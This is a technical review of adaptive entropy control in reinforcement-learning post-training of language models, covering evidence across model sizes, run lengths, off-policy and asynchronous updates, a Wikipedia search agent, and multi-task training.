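Scale can mean a larger model, a longer run, training on older samples, or a wider range of tasks. The evidence for adaptive entropy targets is strongest for long runs, where two controllers kept entropy near or above its target for about 2,000 training steps. Adaptive targets also help when training makes several updates per batch. Most of the controlled comparisons use models with at most 8 billion parameters, and almost all use maths problems.

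### What has been tested?

In the table, a training step is one round of sampling plus the updates that follow it. The last column gives the change in average accuracy in percentage points.

| Scheme | Largest model | Longest run (steps) | Training tasks | Seeds | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1's rule | 32B | 2,160 (7B model) | maths, code | 1 | loosely matched 7B run without the rule | −0.2 |
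| AEnt | 7B | over 175 | maths | 1 | GRPO | +1.8 to +2.8 |
| SIREN | 8B | over 80 | maths | unclear | better of no bonus and a fixed bonus | +0.7 to +1.6 |
| AER | 8B in the main results | unclear | maths | unclear | GRPO | +7.2 and +9.4 |
| EntroPIC | 8B | 2,000 | maths | unclear | GRPO | +3.5 on-policy, +5.4 off-policy |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 8B | unclear | maths | 1 | GRPO | +0.2 and +0.7 |

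(Entropy scheduling isn't in the table because its 32B result came from lowering a clipping limit once, without a controller. The ICML method that raises or lowers entropy as needed has no target level.)

Skywork-OR1's rule is the only one here that other teams have tried. Jin and colleagues got mixed results with it, depending on the target. *EntroPIC*, from a Tencent team, tested it on Qwen3-8B-Base with on-policy updates, and the rule kept entropy above its target. Average accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with GRPO, and pass@N 2.0 points higher. The gain is modest and comes from a single comparison, but the team was promoting a competing method and had little incentive to favor this one.

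The Tencent team also used EntroPIC to train OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and compared the result with QuestA and JustRL, which other teams had trained from the same starting point. EntroPIC averaged 65.4% over nine maths tests, against 63.7% for QuestA and 62.1% for JustRL. Its lead over QuestA comes mostly from the Minerva test, where it scored 36.4% against 25.3%; without Minerva, the lead shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.5. The three models also had different training recipes, so this comparison is weak evidence about entropy control.

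### Larger models

Three papers each tested two sizes from one model family (1.5B and 7B for AEnt and SIREN, 4B and 8B for AER), and in all three the gain was larger for the larger model.

I wouldn't extrapolate from these results. The model sizes differ by at most a factor of five, and the two AEnt runs also used different training problems. AER's lead over Clip-Cov shrank from 1.0 point to 0.4, so its larger lead over GRPO may mostly reflect how badly plain GRPO did on the 8B model. Zhang and colleagues report results for models larger than 8 billion parameters and for other architectures in an appendix.

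Skywork-OR1-32B is evidence that training with an adaptive entropy coefficient can produce a strong model at that size, but there is no matching run without the adaptive coefficient to compare it with.

The table's figures also all come from dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters per token. Even a small update can change which experts handle a token, and the token's probability may then jump. Verma recommends GSPO for these models because it computes the probability ratio over the whole response, where a jump at one token matters less. Plain GRPO didn't always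 collapse in these runs, but it was less safe.

An entropy controller doesn't address this problem, since it adjusts the spread of the next-token distribution and doesn't directly control the router. It could also respond to a routing change as if exploration had changed. An adaptive target may still work on a mixture-of-experts model, but the results for dense models are weak evidence that it will.

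### The cost of whole-vocabulary entropy

Computing an entropy bonus requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 150,000, one array of 32-bit numbers takes 9.6 GB for a 16,000-token response and 19.2 GB for a 32,000-token response. A simple implementation computes all the probabilities, then their logarithms, then the products, so it can need several such arrays at once. These can take up much of the memory even on an 80 GB GPU, which also has to hold model weights and intermediate results.

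Trainers can process the response in blocks. A block of 1,000 tokens needs only 0.6 GB per array, although the program may have to recompute some values when it calculates the gradient. The arrays grow with response length and vocabulary size but not with the number of parameters, so long responses are a bigger problem than large models. In Shen's runs on 1.5B models, a fixed bonus made each update 4% to 8% slower, and that percentage should fall as the rest of the network grows.

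Measuring entropy takes much less computation than computing an entropy bonus. *EntroPIC* defines entropy as the average of $-\log\pi$ over the sampled tokens, which requires only one probability per position. The estimate is noisy for a single response but accurate over the millions of tokens in a large batch. EntroPIC then changes the weights of sampled tokens, so its control rule never requires probabilities for the full vocabulary. Skywork-OR1, AEnt and AER could also use this estimate to set their coefficients, but they would still have to compute the bonus.

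### What do large training projects use?

At around 32 billion parameters, Skywork-OR1-32B was trained with an adaptive coefficient, whereas the DAPO model was trained with clip-higher and no entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues list three other recent projects that leave the bonus out. They attribute the omission to the bonus's sensitivity to its coefficient, but the teams may have had other reasons, such as speed or simplicity.

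In their survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Yang and colleagues cite strong results both with and without an explicit entropy bonus, and conclude that its importance depends heavily on context. Their discussion of entropy regularisation doesn't mention Nemotron-3, DeepSeek-V4 or Gemma 4, three recent open-weight releases whose reports they cite elsewhere, so we can't tell from it whether those models used a bonus.

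A team's decision to leave out the bonus is weak evidence against it. The team may have tested the bonus and found it harmful, or may have copied a recipe that never had one. Only a comparison at the same model size could distinguish these explanations, and the two 32B projects above don't provide a controlled one because they used different starting models, data and clipping limits.

### Longer runs

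In the two longest runs in the table, entropy stayed under control and accuracy kept improving. EntroPIC's run produced about 8.2 million responses over 2,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's run produced about 9.2 million over 2,160 steps.

Long runs matter because some failures come late. In the on-policy comparison in *EntroPIC*, plain GRPO's accuracy declined after about 1,000 steps, once its entropy had dropped. From that point, the other methods improved only slowly, while EntroPIC continued to gain. A 500-step run might have made EntroPIC's controller look unnecessary.

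Verma warns about the same problem with clip-higher, which kept entropy up for a few hundred steps in one run before entropy collapsed. A test that ended before the collapse could easily have made clip-higher look like a lasting fix.

But a long on-policy run doesn't always need a controller. He and colleagues trained their 7B baseline for 2,700 on-policy steps without one, and it did as well as the released model. The difference may come from the sampling temperature, which was 1 in their run and 0.6 in EntroPIC's. At 0.6, He and colleagues saw low entropy from the start on maths data and soon afterwards on code. The starting models and batch sizes also differed, so temperature is only one possible explanation. The Tencent team lists as a limitation that EntroPIC may add little where on-policy training already keeps entropy stable.

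Adaptive targets can maintain entropy for at least 2,000 steps on maths problems. Whether this improves accuracy depends on whether entropy would otherwise have collapsed during the run.

### Several updates per batch

EntroPIC's lead over GRPO was larger with four updates per batch than with one. SIREN worked with 16 updates per batch, although its gain in average accuracy was small.

But entropy control doesn't fully undo the effects of off-policy training. He and colleagues report that even with an adaptive coefficient or a well-chosen clip-higher setting, entropy still falls faster than in on-policy training. The accuracy figures in *EntroPIC* fit this:

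| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, on-policy | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| EntroPIC, on-policy | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 49.3 | 69.4 |
| EntroPIC, four updates per batch | 54.7 | 73.2 |

Off-policy training with the controller did only about as well as on-policy training without it. If a team can use on-policy updates, switching to them seems to help about as much as adding the controller, and doing both helps more.

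Clip-Cov and KL-Cov had the opposite weakness, letting entropy rise out of control in the Tencent team's on-policy runs. A method that works in one of these regimes may therefore fail in the other.

### Asynchronous training and delayed readings

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate responses while others update the model. By the time a response reaches the trainer, the model may have changed several times. EntroPIC and Skywork-OR1 studied a milder version of this problem by varying the number of updates per batch, so we have to infer the effects of longer delays from how the controllers work.

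Take the proportional part of EntroPIC's rule and suppose that each entropy reading is $d$ steps old. Without drift, the gap $e_k$ between entropy and its target follows

$$e_{k+1}=e_k-CK_p\,e_{k-d},$$

where $K_p$ is the controller's gain and $C$ measures how strongly entropy responds to it. The delay limits how large $CK_p$ can be:

| Delay $d$ (steps) | No overshoot up to $CK_p$ = | Gap still closes below $CK_p$ = |
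|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.043 | 0.18 |

EntroPIC uses $K_p=1$. Suppose the controller acts with a delay of eight steps. If a weight of 1 moves entropy by 0.01 nats per step, then $CK_p$ is 0.01 and the delay does no harm. At 0.1 nats per step, entropy overshoots the target but eventually settles. At 0.2 nats per step, entropy swings around the target by growing amounts. The integral term reduces the stability margin somewhat.

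A delayed entropy reading is mainly a problem when entropy changes quickly, which is also when a controller is most useful. In He and colleagues' off-policy runs without a bonus, entropy collapsed within a few steps, so a reading from eight steps earlier could still look healthy.

Skywork-OR1 adjusts the coefficient in fixed increments of 0.005, which adds to the overshoot. When entropy rises past the target, a controller with an eight-step delay leaves the bonus on for eight more training steps and raises the coefficient by another 0.04, four times the largest fixed coefficient in the team's sweep. A smaller increment would reduce the overshoot but also slow the response to an entropy collapse.

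Trainers can avoid part of the delay by computing entropy with the current weights, since the update must run the current model on the sampled responses anyway. The prefixes would still come from an older model, so the measurement would miss changes in what the current model tends to write.

Some systems save time by generating responses with a compressed copy of the model, which can add another mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Verma tested a 4-bit copy and found that one token's probability differed between the two by a factor of about 825, and 18.6% of the probability ratios were outside the clipping limits. Such training is off-policy even with only one update per batch, and entropy measured from the compressed copy could also be wrong. Milder compression had less effect. Two 14B runs, one with 16-bit generation and one with 8-bit, sustained almost the same entropy (0.82 and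 0.83).

The evidence for adaptive targets is therefore reasonably good for up to four updates per batch, and SIREN's result at 16 updates is encouraging. With long delays, the gain or step size matters more, and a setting that works in synchronous training could make entropy oscillate.

### A search agent

Tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns differ from maths problems in length, rewards and text. Verma's book, dated July 2026, gives a detailed account of entropy control in this setting. The model was Qwen3-4B, and it learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Verma trained a small set of add-on weights rather than the full model, and tried five approaches:

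| Run | Entropy control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | none | fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| v2 | fixed bonus | exploded |
| v3 | smaller fixed bonus | accounts differ |
| v4 | clip-higher | collapsed later |
| v5 | Clip-Cov, with clip-higher | stayed between about 0.73 and 0.64, up to step 750 |

Verma concludes that a global bonus has no stable setting, because it is either too weak to prevent entropy collapse or so strong that entropy explodes. The evidence that the smaller bonus was too weak is unclear. According to one table in the book, the pressure toward collapse returned with that bonus, but according to another, entropy still exploded, only more slowly. If the second table is right, both bonuses were too large, and a still smaller one might have worked for a while. The account of these runs doesn't give either coefficient.

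The v5 result also has more than one possible cause. According to Verma's log, this run combined Clip-Cov with a different reward, which credited good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. In the plot comparing all five runs, most of each curve is interpolated between a few logged values, so the smooth, shrinking oscillation in the plot isn't direct evidence of how entropy changed.

The accuracy results are noisier still. Between steps 500 and 750, v5 gained 8.4 points on one question set and 5.6 on another, but each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three and two questions. Its best TriviaQA score, 66.7%, dropped to 55.6% in one evaluation with 500 questions and to 44.0% in another. Verma hasn't resolved the difference between the two larger evaluations, though v5 remained the best of its family in both. Accuracy later declined even though entropy hadn't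 collapsed.

Verma reports on one project with a small model, and none of its five runs used an adaptive coefficient. Verma blames the bonus's failure on its constant strength, which an adaptive coefficient would change. Clip-Cov has no target and doesn't measure entropy, though Verma calls it a feedback controller.

In the v1 readings, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070, which Verma describes as a collapse. Skywork-OR1's target of 0.2 nats would have switched the entropy bonus on almost immediately. AER's target, 40% of initial entropy, would have been 0.075, so it would have allowed nearly all of the fall. At least one of these defaults must be wrong for this agent, and we can't tell which from the maths results.

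Agent training also complicates measuring entropy, because a transcript contains retrieved documents as well as the model's own words. Verma warns against training on the retrieved text. The entropy average should exclude it too. Otherwise the average would partly measure how well the model predicts those documents.

Entropy may not be the bottleneck. In a second project in the book, Verma trained Qwen3-14B to fix software bugs, rewarding it only if the repaired code passed its tests. Without entropy control, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and responses shrank to about four tokens. Adding Clip-Cov and a KL penalty kept the next run from collapsing. After several more changes, a later version stayed stable until step 146 but didn't learn to solve the tasks, which Verma considers too hard for a model of that size. If almost no samples succeed, making them more varied may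 not help.

The table of recommended settings in Verma's book does include an entropy bonus of 0.0001 for on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model scores the student's own responses. The teacher gives feedback on every token, so training may affect entropy differently than it does with one reward per response.

### One target for several tasks

Large projects often train on several tasks at once, and the usual controllers use only one entropy average for all of them. Verma found that entropy levels varied widely between projects. The 14B runs mostly stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 nats, while the mixture-of-experts runs reached ceilings between 2.68 and 3.84. Verma advises against comparing entropy across tasks at all.

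Suppose half of the tokens in a batch come from maths, with an entropy of 0.15 nats, and half from an agent task, with 0.70. The average is 0.425. With a target of 0.2, the bonus is off, and it would stay off even if the maths entropy collapsed to zero, because the average would still be 0.35.

A higher target causes a different error. With a target of 0.4, the bonus is off at first. If the agent's share of the tokens then drops from 50% to 30%, perhaps because its responses get shorter, the average falls to 0.315. The controller then turns on the bonus for every token, even though the model's entropy on each task has not changed.

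AER's difficulty-dependent coefficients don't avoid this problem, because a single entropy average sets the scale for all of them. A relative target doesn't help either if the mix of tasks changes after the first step.

The simplest remedy is to measure entropy separately for each task and give each its own target and coefficient. This multiplies the number of settings, and the entropy estimates for rare tasks will be noisy. Another option is to train the tasks separately. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe such a pipeline for Nemotron-3, in which specialised teacher models learn their own domains and one student model then learns from them. Each teacher could have its own entropy target, though Yang and colleagues don't say whether Nemotron-3's teachers had one.

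The closest test of a shared target is Skywork-OR1, which trained its 7B and 32B models on maths and code together with a target of 0.2 nats. Both models improved on both. Skywork-OR1 doesn't report entropy separately for maths and code, so we can't tell whether the shared target kept entropy up on both or whether high entropy on one offset low entropy on the other.
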